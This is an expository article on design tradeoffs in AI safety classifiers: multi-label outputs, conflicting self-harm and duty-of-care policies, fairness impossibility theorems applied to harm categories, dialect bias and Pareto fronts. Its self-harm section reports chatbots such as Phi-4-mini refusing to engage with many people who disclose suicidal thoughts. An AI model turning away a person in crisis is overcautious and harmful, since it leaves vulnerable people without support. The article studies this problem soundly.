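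A classifier that can assign only one label per text will miss a category whenever a text belongs to two, even if it can identify both correctly. For example, a prompt that asks for both a bomb recipe and a computer virus belongs to two categories, but a single label can cover only one. If 40 percent of the texts in each category belong to both, the two miss rates add up to at least 40 percent.

Exclusive labels can also make the verdict wrong. YuFeng-XGuard compares only the named category's probability with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the model assigns 0.45 to weapons, 0.45 to cybercrime and 0.10 to "harmless", the prompt passes even though the total probability of harm is 0.90. Adding up the probabilities of all the harm categories and comparing the total with the threshold would fix this particular failure.

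### Allowing more than one label

The simplest remedy is to let the classifier output both labels. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels for a text with one true label. Such a classifier can meet any ceilings on the miss rates, if necessary by returning every label. The best rule gives each label its own threshold and returns every label whose probability reaches it. The paper proves that this rule wrongly assigns each label as rarely as the ceilings allow, and therefore also returns the fewest labels per text on average.

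In the self-harm example, giving both labels to every ambiguous text removes all the misses, but 40 percent of the texts in each category then carry a wrong extra label. If misses are capped at 10 percent in each category, the classifier needs to give the correct label to only three quarters of each category's ambiguous texts. Since it can't tell which category an ambiguous text belongs to, it also gives the wrong label to three quarters of each category's ambiguous texts, which is 30 percent of all the texts in that category.

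The effect on the false positive rate depends on how common the neighbouring category is. If suicidal texts make up 1 percent of all texts that aren't self-harm, wrongly labelling 30 percent of them as self-harm adds only 0.3 percentage points to the self-harm false positive rate. An operator may accept that. The false positive rate rises as the permitted miss rates fall. In an example with three classes, Sadinle and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 20 to 10 and then to 5 percent. At 20 percent, some cases got no label. At 5 percent, every case got at least one, and cases in a wide zone got several. *Set-valued classification* (2021), a review of the field, treats the number of labels per case and the error rate as the two quantities to balance.

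Another way to avoid the tradeoff is to merge the two categories. The policy in *Beyond Simulations* distinguishes suicidal ideation from self-harm in its instructions but uses one flag for both, so confusing them no longer counts as an error. The operator can no longer respond differently to each, but this doesn't matter if both would get the same response anyway, such as being blocked.

### When two policies require opposite actions

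Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking of killing themselves. A self-harm rule that covers all talk of suicide calls for blocking the message, but a duty-of-care rule calls for answering it, because turning away a person in crisis may itself do harm. If the self-harm rule requires blocking at least 90 percent of such messages and the duty-of-care rule allows blocking at most 10 percent, no blocking rate satisfies both, even if the classifier recognizes every such message.

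Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight language models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum. Without extra instructions, Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21 to 28 percent of the posts, depending on the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 19 percent, and GPT-4o-mini with 3 to 7 percent. The other five models rarely declined. These refusals came from the chatbots themselves, but a person is in much the same position when a safety classifier blocks their message.

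The models seem to refuse people seeking support for suicidal thoughts partly because they were trained to refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and extracted a pattern associated with refusing. When they removed this pattern, Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals of people disclosing suicidal thoughts fell from between 20 and 31 percent to below 1 percent. The test posts were chosen to include many that the model had refused.

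A block-or-allow verdict had drawbacks either way, because allowing the conversation often led to riskier responses. When the researchers removed the refusal pattern from Phi-4-mini, the share of its responses to the Reddit posts that contained at least one risky element, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information, rose from 45 to 71 percent. Across the two models and three datasets they tested this way, risk rose in five of six comparisons.

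*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) applies the same judgment when scoring chatbots. It counts both helping with preparations for suicide and abruptly changing the subject after an explicit disclosure as active harm. Responses that assess the person's safety and direct them to specific crisis services count as protective.

### What richer actions can solve

The self-harm rule is meant to keep instructions from someone who might use them, and the duty-of-care rule is meant to avoid abandoning that person. A protective response can satisfy both by offering support while withholding the instructions. Such a response is neither a block nor a simple pass, which suggests that the conflict comes from the list of permitted actions.

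Companies already use such actions. OpenAI writes in *Helping people when they need it most* that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and shows a banner pointing to human support. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, users may see helplines or a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through a crisis.

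Goel and colleagues' experiment gives fairly strong evidence that a better response can serve both aims. Clinicians on the team wrote a protocol with three levels of concern and instructions for each. With the protocol, the share of risky responses fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the models that had refused most refused less often. When the models also received labels describing the post, the share of risky responses fell in all 24 combinations. On the Reddit posts, it fell from 18–64 percent to 2–3 percent.

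Labels alone did much worse. On the Reddit posts, they cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 13 to 1 percent but raised its share of risky responses from 56 to 72 percent. A safety classifier that passes its flag to a chatbot may therefore make the chatbot's responses riskier unless the chatbot also has instructions for handling the flag. Another language model scored all these responses, and the experiment didn't measure whether they helped anyone in distress.

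Actions milder than blocking also use less of the shared false positive budget. Ray shows that if a safe substitute burdens a legitimate user only a fraction *ℓ* as much as a block does, the burden of false positives falls from *α* to at most *ℓα*. For instance, if a helpline banner above a normal answer is a tenth as bothersome as a block, showing it wrongly on 9.6 percent of harmless texts bothers users about as much as wrongly blocking 0.96 percent. Operators can then set lower thresholds and miss fewer harmful texts.

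A system that can take only one action per text still has to choose among blocking, informing, comforting and referring. This is a single-label problem, so texts that look alike but need different actions create the same tradeoff as before. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude on sensitive topics that teenagers raise. It concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably balance giving information, listening supportively and referring people to outside help. The tradeoff is weaker when actions can be combined, such as showing a banner next to a supportive answer.

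A referral that satisfies the policy may also do little for the person. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 experts. Many respondents had used a chatbot because they couldn't get professional care or feared burdening other people. Crisis hotlines help those who call, but Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people called after seeing a referral without context. They recommend that chatbots prepare users to contact another person. Goel and colleagues likewise counted a referral as a failure to engage if it replaced a real answer.

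Stronger interventions can bring back a conflict between policies. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) proposes matching the response to clinical severity, from monitoring and sharing resources to human outreach and emergency referral. It also warns that surveillance could deter people from seeking help. A rule requiring outreach to anyone at imminent risk may conflict with a promise of confidentiality to the same person, and no intermediate action fully satisfies both.

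Harm categories also share a limited amount of human review time. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that found all of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other users would send about 9 million people a week to reviewers, and 13 percent of those people would be at risk by that definition. Reviewers also have to handle threats, child safety and weapons, so lowering the self-harm threshold leaves them less time for the other categories.

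## What the fairness impossibility theorems imply for harm categories

Tradeoffs between harm categories arise when the categories share a verdict, a label or a team of reviewers. They can also arise when each category has its own output, if the developer wants the categories to be equal in some respect. For example, a developer might want a flag to be equally reliable in every category, or want the classifier to miss the same share of weapons requests as of hate speech. The best-known results about such requirements are two impossibility theorems from research on fairness between groups of people. The theorems rule out certain combinations of equalities, but they don't show that a classifier has to get worse at detecting hate speech to get better at detecting weapons requests.

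### The dispute over COMPAS

Both theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

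ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. ProPublica compared false positive rates, Northpointe compared precision, and black and white defendants had different base rates of reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed data in which 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years.

### Two lines that meet at one point

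*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that in each group, a share *s* of the people with score *s* are positive cases (here, people who reoffend). The second, balance for the positive class, means that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third, balance for the negative class, means the same for negative cases.

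Applying this to a safety classifier means treating each pair of a text and a category as one case, so a text scored in 13 categories gives 13 cases. The category serves as the group, and a case is positive if the text is harmful in that category.

The proof is short. In a category with base rate *p*, let *x* be the average score of the harmless texts and *y* the average score of the harmful ones. If the score is calibrated, 100 texts with score 0.3 include 30 harmful ones, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding over all scores, the total score in the category equals the number of harmful texts. Dividing by the number of texts gives

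(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

This is a straight line that passes through *x* = 0, *y* = 1 whatever the base rate. Two categories with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so their lines meet only at that point. The balance conditions require both categories to have the same *x* and the same *y*, so both must be at that point, where prediction is perfect because every harmless text scores 0 and every harmful text scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies the conditions.

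Suppose 5 percent of texts are hate speech and 0.1 percent are weapons requests, and a calibrated classifier gives harmful texts an average score of 0.8 in both categories. Harmless texts must then average 0.0105 for hate speech and 0.0002 for weapons, so the hate speech average is about 53 times higher. This result doesn't depend on how the model computes its scores, so it also applies to larger models unless they classify every text perfectly.

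Since exact equality is a lot to ask, Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error *ε*, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(*ε*) or harmful cases in both groups average at least 1 − *f*(*ε*), where

*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + ¾).

With a tolerance of 1 percent, *f* is 0.105. The two base rates in the example differ by 0.049, which is less than *f*, so the approximate theorem doesn't constrain them.

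This apparent loophole for rare harms comes from measuring the gap between base rates as a difference. The slope of each line depends on the odds *p* / (1 − *p*), which differ by a factor of 53. An inequality partway through the proof retains the odds. With these base rates and the same 1 percent tolerance, it implies that weapons requests must average about 0.98 or more, which is still close to perfect prediction.

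### Precision and the two error rates

Chouldechova studied yes-or-no ratings instead of scores. Of *N* texts, *pN* are harmful, and the classifier flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR harmless texts, where FPR is the false positive rate. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

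FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR).

Given the base rate, any two of the other three quantities determine the third. The table applies the identity to categories where the classifier misses 10 percent of harmful texts.

| Base rate | False positive rate if precision is 90% | Precision if the false positive rate is 0.53% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 63% |
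| 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |

Suppose 100,000 texts include 5,000 cases of hate speech and 100 weapons requests, and a classifier catches 90 percent of each. For 90 percent precision in both categories, it can make at most 500 wrong flags for hate speech and 10 for weapons. If it made 500 wrong hate speech flags and had the same false positive rate for weapons, it would make more than 500 wrong weapons flags alongside the 90 correct ones.

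So categories with different base rates can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at the same time. The usual statement of the theorem makes an exception only for a perfect classifier, but the identity also allows some imperfect ones. For example, a classifier with no false positives that misses 20 percent of the harmful texts in every category satisfies all three equalities, because its precision is 100 percent in each category.

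### Carrying the theorems over to categories

Most of the premises still hold when the cases are texts rather than people. Each defendant in the data belongs to one group, whereas a text can be both a threat and hate speech. Treating each text-category pair as a case solves this, because each pair belongs to one category. Pairs from the same text are not independent, but the proofs don't need independence because they use only counts and averages within each group. The number of categories doesn't matter either, since any two with different base rates produce the conflict.

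A safety classifier can also use the category it is scoring, whereas many people would object to a court tool that used race. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even when the inputs reveal the group, so it applies to an operator who runs a separate model for each category. Such an operator can still meet at once all the targets that can be met separately. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns conditions that compare categories, while these targets are set for each category on its own.

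Harm categories with different base rates are easy to find, but there may be no reason to treat the categories equally. Two defendants who will not reoffend are alike in the respect that matters to a court, so treating them differently because of race is hard to defend. There is no comparable reason to treat an insult and a request for a biological weapon equally.

### Equality is not the same as a ceiling

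Suppose the targets for each category are at most 1 percent false positives and at most 10 percent misses. A classifier that stays within the miss limit meets them whether its false positive rates are 0.53 percent for hate speech and 0.01 percent for weapons, or 0.53 percent for both. In the second case, the identity implies only that precision differs between the categories.

Requiring a minimum precision for a category also limits its false positive rate, and the limit is tighter for rarer categories. If no classifier can meet the limit for weapons, accepting more errors on hate speech won't make it achievable.

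Requiring equal error rates, by contrast, ties the categories together. As *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) explains for groups of people, strict equality confines every group's error rates to the overlap of all the groups' ROC regions. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, weapons requests had a separation of 3 from harmless texts, and hate speech had 2. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier could miss as few as 25 percent of weapons requests but must miss at least 63 percent of hate speech. If the error rates must be equal, it has to miss at least 63 percent of both.

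That is a cross-category tradeoff, because to catch more weapons requests, the operator also has to catch more hate speech and accept more false positives in that harder category. Dropping the requirement that miss rates be equal removes the tradeoff, but a larger model doesn't if the texts themselves are ambiguous. Loosening the requirement helps a little. If the miss rates may differ by 5 percentage points, the classifier can miss 58 percent of weapons requests instead of 63. The impossibility theorems don't cause the tradeoff, since it also occurs when the base rates are identical.

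### When a developer might want equality

One plausible reason is convenience. If a score of 0.7 means the same thing in every category, a reviewer or a downstream program can interpret it without checking its category. Calibration within each category is enough for this, and requiring it alone creates no conflict.

Problems arise when the operator also applies the same threshold to every category, as DuoGuard does by default. Suppose hate speech and weapons requests are equally easy to recognize, both with a separation of 3, and have base rates of 5 and 0.1 percent. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 30 percent of hate speech and 79 percent of weapons requests. Weapons requests are so rare that the classifier needs much stronger evidence to give one a probability of 0.5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same pattern in an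 example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, where the group with the lower base rate has more misses and fewer false positives at every shared threshold.

Precision also differs in the weapons example, at 85 percent for hate speech and 75 percent for weapons, even though the scores are calibrated. Chouldechova noted that this can happen. Precision is an average over all texts above the threshold, and the scores there may be spread differently in each category.

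A manager of human reviewers might prefer equal precision, so that no team spends most of its day on false alarms. The teams' workloads would still differ, because with the table's numbers, 90 percent precision gives 5,000 hate-speech flags and 100 weapons flags. A company might also promise to catch the same share of every kind of harm, which means equal false negative rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that these equal rates may be what matters when a flag only triggers a second look, and that calibration matters most when someone compares the score with one threshold.

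Each of these aims requires one or two equalities. It's hard to think of an operator who needs all of them at once.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

A developer can sometimes have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. The impossibility results apply when a single output has to meet both conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions produced by a common threshold to have equal error rates.

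Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05 percent and misses 10 percent of harmful texts in both categories, again with base rates of 5 percent for hate speech and 0.1 percent for weapons. Of the texts it flags for hate speech, 99 percent are harmful, compared with 64 percent of those it flags for weapons. The developer can set each text's score to the share of harmful texts in its group, which gives flagged texts scores of 0.99 for hate speech and 0.64 for weapons, and unflagged texts scores of 0.005 and 0.0001. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the classifier's original decisions, so the error rates stay equal across categories. Precision still differs, as Chouldechova's identity implies.

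This works only if flagged texts are harmful with a probability of at least the threshold *c* in every category, and unflagged texts with a probability below it. The rarest category sets the first limit:

(1 − FNR) / FPR ≥ *c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

At a threshold of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.1 percent, the classifier must flag harmful texts at no less than 999 times the rate at which it flags harmless ones. If it misses 10 percent of harmful texts, its false positive rate can be no higher than 0.09 percent, and if error rates must be equal across categories, the same limit applies to hate speech. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises that limit to 8.9 percent. The most common category sets the limit on the share of harmful texts that can go unflagged.

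The method removed the racial gap in error rates from COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar also tested it on simulated lending decisions. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Using their method, it approved 72.7 percent of each group. The lender's loss rose only from 0.517 to 0.532, but creditworthy applicants with more education were approved less often. The method also uses some randomization, so a safety classifier built with it could give identical texts different scores.

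### How much a tolerance helps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They allowed precision and both error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups, and found many feasible combinations when base rates were up to 10 points apart, and sometimes 20. They then examined 32 pairings of an outcome with a way of grouping people, from five real datasets. In 29 of them, some selection of cases met the constraints.

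This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers used the true outcomes to search for a suitable selection. They showed that one exists, but not that a model could find it from the inputs. Low base rates also made the problem harder. No selection worked for a German exam with base rates of 9 and 27 percent, while selections did work for long commutes, with base rates of 49 to 69 percent. Harm categories usually have lower base rates than either of these examples.

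For rare harms, a tolerance in percentage points can also allow large relative differences. False positive rates of 0.53 and 0.01 percent are only half a point apart, so a classifier with 90 percent precision and 10 percent misses in both categories would pass the 5-point test while wrongly flagging about 50 times as many texts for hate speech as for weapons. An operator who cares only about the total number of harmless texts flagged may accept this, since both rates are low. For an operator who wants equal rates, a tolerance stated as a ratio would be better.

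Another proposed solution relies on people changing their behaviour in response to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can then coexist. By Chouldechova's identity, a rule that produces false positives could achieve this only by making the groups' base rates equal. It's hard to see how moderation would make weapons requests as common as insults.

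### The price of keeping scores calibrated

A developer could insist on calibration and settle for one balance condition. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that if no better score is available for the group with the larger errors, the only way to equalize the errors is to make the other group's score worse. The paper's method ignores the score for a random share of that other group's cases and substitutes the group's base rate, which keeps the score calibrated. The paper also proved that no other calibrated method produces lower errors.

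Randomly replacing scores to equalize their averages across harm categories is plainly a bad idea. Suppose harmful texts average 0.9 for weapons and 0.7 for hate speech. To lower the weapons average to 0.7, the classifier would have to replace its weapons score with 0.001 for a randomly chosen 22 percent of texts.

Balancing the scores of harmless texts is impossible in this example. Harmless texts average 0.016 on the hate-speech score, but they would average only 0.001 on a useless weapons score that always equals the base rate, and less on any more informative calibrated score. The two averages could match only if the hate-speech score became nearly perfect, with harmful texts averaging at least 0.98. Pleiss and colleagues likewise could not equalize the average COMPAS scores of people who did not reoffend while keeping the scores calibrated.

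Weakening the calibration requirement doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates also conflict with one weaker form. Dropping calibration altogether allows both error rates to match wherever the ROC regions overlap. For harm categories this is a fairly small loss, because the operator knows the category and can set a separate threshold for each.

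A more accurate model reduces the conflict without ending it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that, for any score that is calibrated over all cases together,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (*a* − *b*).

Here *a* is one group's share of the positive cases and *b* is its share of the negative cases. The left side sums the differences between the groups, weighted by how common each kind of case is. In the running example, hate speech makes up 98 percent of the harmful cases and 49 percent of the harmless ones, so *a* − *b* is 0.49. Halving the mean squared error halves the total the developer has to divide between imbalance and miscalibration. Differences in opposite directions can cancel, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each difference is small.

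### Dialects and target groups within hate speech

The theorems apply literally when the category stays fixed and the groups are groups of people. Suppose 4 percent of posts in one dialect and 2 percent in another are hate speech. If, in both dialects, 90 percent of flags are correct (the classifier's precision) and the classifier misses 10 percent of hate speech, it wrongly flags 0.42 percent of harmless posts in the first dialect and 0.20 percent in the second. People who wrote nothing hateful then face about twice the risk of a wrongful flag because of their dialect. They have a claim to equal treatment, but unless the classifier makes no false positives, the operator can equalize that risk only by letting precision or miss rates differ between the dialects.

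Measured base rates can be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 research by Sap and colleagues, who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

Biased labels can make base rates appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 2 percent of posts in each of two dialects are hateful, but annotators also mark 2 percent of the harmless posts in one dialect as hateful. The measured base rate for that dialect is then about 4 percent. A classifier that reproduced these labels exactly would appear to make no errors, but about half its flags in that dialect would be wrong. An operator who explained unequal treatment by unequal base rates would be relying on the annotators'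 mistakes.

Dialect can also cause errors in the opposite direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the safety filters around image generators and found that one filter gave harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English much higher toxicity scores, while another was worse at detecting harmful content in the same dialect.

Not every gap between groups follows from the theorems. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven target groups such as women, Muslims and immigrants. For every group, 325 sentences were hateful and 96 were not. Hy4 Preview's miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points above. Because the base rates were equal, no impossibility theorem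 made these gaps unavoidable.

The models' stated reasons suggest that they applied the rule differently to women. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught the same sentence about another group. In 22 of those, it described the sentence about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited the other group's protected status. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the sentences about women, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the others', so it may simply flag more sentences.

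Audits that compare only how often a classifier flags comments about each group can't show whether its error rates differ between groups. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared flag rates across demographic groups for four commercial moderation services and found the largest gaps for sexual orientation. But an accurate classifier will flag a larger share of the comments about one group if a larger share of them are abusive. The study's fairness baseline, which labels comments safe or unsafe at random, has almost equal flag rates even though it can't distinguish safe comments from unsafe ones.

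Separate thresholds are harder to justify for dialects than for harm categories, because the classifier would have to infer someone's dialect, sometimes wrongly, and then hold them to a different standard. Pleiss and colleagues recommend improving predictions for the group with the larger errors by collecting more data or finding more informative inputs. Approximate equality is harder to achieve across finer groups, such as women who write in a particular dialect. Bell and colleagues proved that the largest gap in base rates between such subgroups is at least as wide as the gap between the broader groups.

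## How Pareto fronts separate missing information from a weak model

When a classifier retrained to catch more hate speech misses more weapons requests, the cause might be a small model, a lack of data or a limit that no model could overcome. To tell these apart, the operator can compare the classifier's error rates with those possible under different conditions. The comparison uses the Pareto front, the points in a feasible region where no error rate can fall without another rising.

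### Corners and slopes

A classifier for two harm categories has four error rates, a false positive rate and a miss rate for each category, which is too many to plot on one simple chart. The operator can fix the false positive rates and plot only the miss rates, with weapons requests on the horizontal axis and hate speech on the vertical axis. Better classifiers are lower and further to the left.

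In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a classifier with 1 percent false positives in each category misses at least 25 percent of weapons requests and at least 63 percent of hate speech. With separate outputs, one classifier can reach both minimums. The feasible region is a rectangle whose Pareto front is a single point, the lower left corner at (25, 63). The categories don't trade off against each other, because from any other point the operator can lower one miss rate without raising the other.

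If the categories share one verdict and a budget of 1 percent wrongful blocks, the Pareto front slopes downward. The three ways of dividing the budget in the earlier table give the points (26, 86), (34, 72) and (54, 64). Each step from one point to the next catches more hate speech but misses more weapons requests.

A chart of trained classifiers shows only the results those classifiers achieved. In *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, Everson and Fieldsend (2005) searched for the Pareto fronts of single-label classifiers. They counted each way of mistaking one class for another as a separate error rate, so three classes have six rates and 28 harm categories would have 756. One classifier beats another if it is no worse on any rate and better on at least one. The search keeps a collection of classifiers that don't beat each other. Each round, it randomly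 alters one classifier's parameters, tries 100 sets of weights for the different errors, and adds any result that nothing in the collection beats.

The test data were 300 points from three overlapping classes. After 10,000 rounds, the search had collected about 7,500 versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has two adjustable parameters and labels a point by looking at the points around it. It collected about 4,800 versions of a small neural network with 33 parameters. The two classifiers' Pareto fronts differed in detail although the data were the same, so at least one front was not the limit set by the data.

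A measured front can also overstate how well the classifiers perform. Everson and Fieldsend generated the points, so they knew the best boundaries between the classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier with the fewest errors, 32 out of 300, had slightly different boundaries because the search had fitted them to those particular points. Developers should measure a front on texts they didn't use to train or choose between models.

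### Four nested regions

A trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one for several reasons. Each row of the table describes a feasible region that lies inside the one above it.

| Region | Classifiers it contains | What enlarges it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every rule that uses the available inputs | More context, such as the whole conversation or the user's verified identity |
| Architecture | Rules that the chosen kind of model can compute | A larger model, or a separate model for each category |
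| Data | Rules that the best training method could find with the available examples | More examples, or more accurate labels |
| Training run | Rules that the developer's own training produced | Longer training, a better training method, or different weights for the categories |

Changing the policy or the form of the decision also moves the outermost boundary, because it changes which errors count. Enlarging one region doesn't necessarily enlarge the regions inside it. For instance, a bigger model may be no better at recognizing a rare harm if it learns from the same 50 examples.

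A tradeoff between harm categories is fundamental if it appears on the front of the outermost region, and contingent if it appears only further in. Suppose a classifier with separate outputs misses 30 percent of weapons requests and 80 percent of hate speech, and retraining it with more weight on hate speech changes those rates to 45 and 68 percent. Suppose also that the outermost front is a single corner, where the classifier would miss 25 percent of weapons requests and 63 percent of hate speech. Both rates are lower there than in either trained model, and the corner involves no tradeoff, so the tradeoff between the trained models is contingent.

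The developer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time while holding the false positive rates fixed. If a larger model misses only 28 and 66 percent after training on the same data, the first model was too small. If a larger model doesn't help but more examples of hate speech do, the data were the problem. If a better training method improves both rates with the same model and data, the original training run was the problem. A change that doesn't help is weaker evidence than one that does, since the developer may have trained the larger model badly.

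The developer can make this diagnosis without knowing where the corner lies. The proof for separate outputs holds for any distribution of texts, so the outermost front always has a corner if each category has its own output and its own targets. Any slope in such a classifier's front is therefore contingent, unless it is only noise in the test results. With one shared verdict, the outermost front itself usually slopes, so the developer has to estimate its position to know how much a better model could help.

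### A frontier for accuracy and fairness

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimated an outermost front for a related problem, the tradeoff between accuracy and equal treatment of groups of people. They divide a model's discrimination into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data distribution, so it remains however well the developer builds the model. Epistemic discrimination comes from the developer's choices and from not knowing the best fair model. This second part covers all the gaps between the four regions in the table, and Wang and colleagues leave a finer breakdown to future work.

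The two terms come from research on uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same distinction and points out that the choice of a fairness standard is also uncertain. A common cutoff for unfairness, a ratio of 0.8, rests on legal precedent and tradition. An operator's error targets for each category may have no firmer basis.

Wang and colleagues define their frontier as the solution to

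maximize P(*Ŷ* = *Y*) over all classifiers, subject to *D* ≤ *α*,

where *Y* is the true label, *Ŷ* is the prediction and *D* is a measure of unfairness. One such measure, equalized odds, is the largest difference between groups in how often people with the same true label get a given prediction. Varying the tolerance *α* traces the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each level of fairness.

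Accuracy and fairness both depend only on a table that gives the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and true label, so there is no need to search through every possible classifier, which would be impractical. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, the table has eight entries. The hard part is working out which tables a real classifier could produce from the inputs. For example, if the inputs contained no information about the group or the label, every row would have to be the same. When Wang and colleagues didn't restrict the calculation to achievable tables, the calculated accuracy was close to 100 percent at every tolerance, which is too high to be a useful limit.

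They stated the restriction exactly using a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One source of information, which statisticians call an experiment, is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. A classifier's prediction depends only on its inputs and perhaps some randomness, so a table is possible exactly when the inputs are at least as informative as the predictions.

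This gives a test that any table must pass. Imagine a bet with *k* options, where option *i* pays an amount *a*ᵢ that depends on the person's group and true label. Someone who sees only the prediction can't win more on average than someone who sees all the inputs *X*:

E[max*ᵢ* E(*a*ᵢ | *Ŷ*)] ≤ E[max*ᵢ* E(*a*ᵢ | *X*)].

For example, suppose the bet is to guess the true label, and the best possible guesser with all the inputs is right 90 percent of the time. Then no classifier can produce a table that would let someone guess correctly 95 percent of the time from the prediction alone. Wang and colleagues proved that a table is possible if it passes this test for every bet.

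There are infinitely many bets, so the algorithm adds them gradually. It finds the most accurate table that satisfies the fairness limit and the bets added so far, looks for the bet that this table violates most, adds it and repeats. In the experiments, each bet had six options and the algorithm ran for 20 rounds. Leaving out the remaining bets can only make the frontier look too good, so the result is an upper bound if the estimated probabilities are accurate. Trained classifiers give lower bounds, and the true frontier lies between the two.

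### Complete data and missing values

Wang and colleagues compared this frontier with five existing methods for making classifiers fairer. They used the COMPAS data on defendants and the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. On both datasets, the best methods came close to the upper bound, so their results and the bound must both have been close to the true frontier, which lies between them. The results were similar for German credit records and for a study of school students with four racial groups and five bands of test scores. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that counted nearly 400 fairness methods, and they expect diminishing returns from developing more for data like these.

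They then deleted input values at random. Each value had a 10 percent chance of being deleted for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, and a 10, 50 or 70 percent chance for women and black defendants. They filled each gap with the most common value for that input. As the second group lost more data, both the frontier and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell. Predictions for that group became less reliable, and the fairness limit then lowered performance for the other group as well. A better training method can't recover the lost accuracy if the information is no longer in the inputs. Some of the loss may come from the way they filled the gaps, which left the classifier with no record of which values were missing.

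The near-optimal results are limited evidence that safety classifiers can also come close to optimal. Wang and colleagues treated each dataset as the entire population, training on all of it and drawing test cases from the same records, so a shortage of training data couldn't cause a gap. The Adult experiment also used only six inputs, with ages and working hours grouped into bands, so many people shared the same inputs and counting them gave the probability of each label. Almost every long text is unique, so counting would make nearly every label look certain.

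### When the text doesn't reveal who is asking

The information missing from a safety classifier's input is often about the user. A nurse and a poisoner may type the same question about a lethal dose, and a model given only the question has to classify both the same way. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that reads each prompt on its own, and reports that some of the prompts the model missed were harmless in isolation but harmful in the wider conversation.

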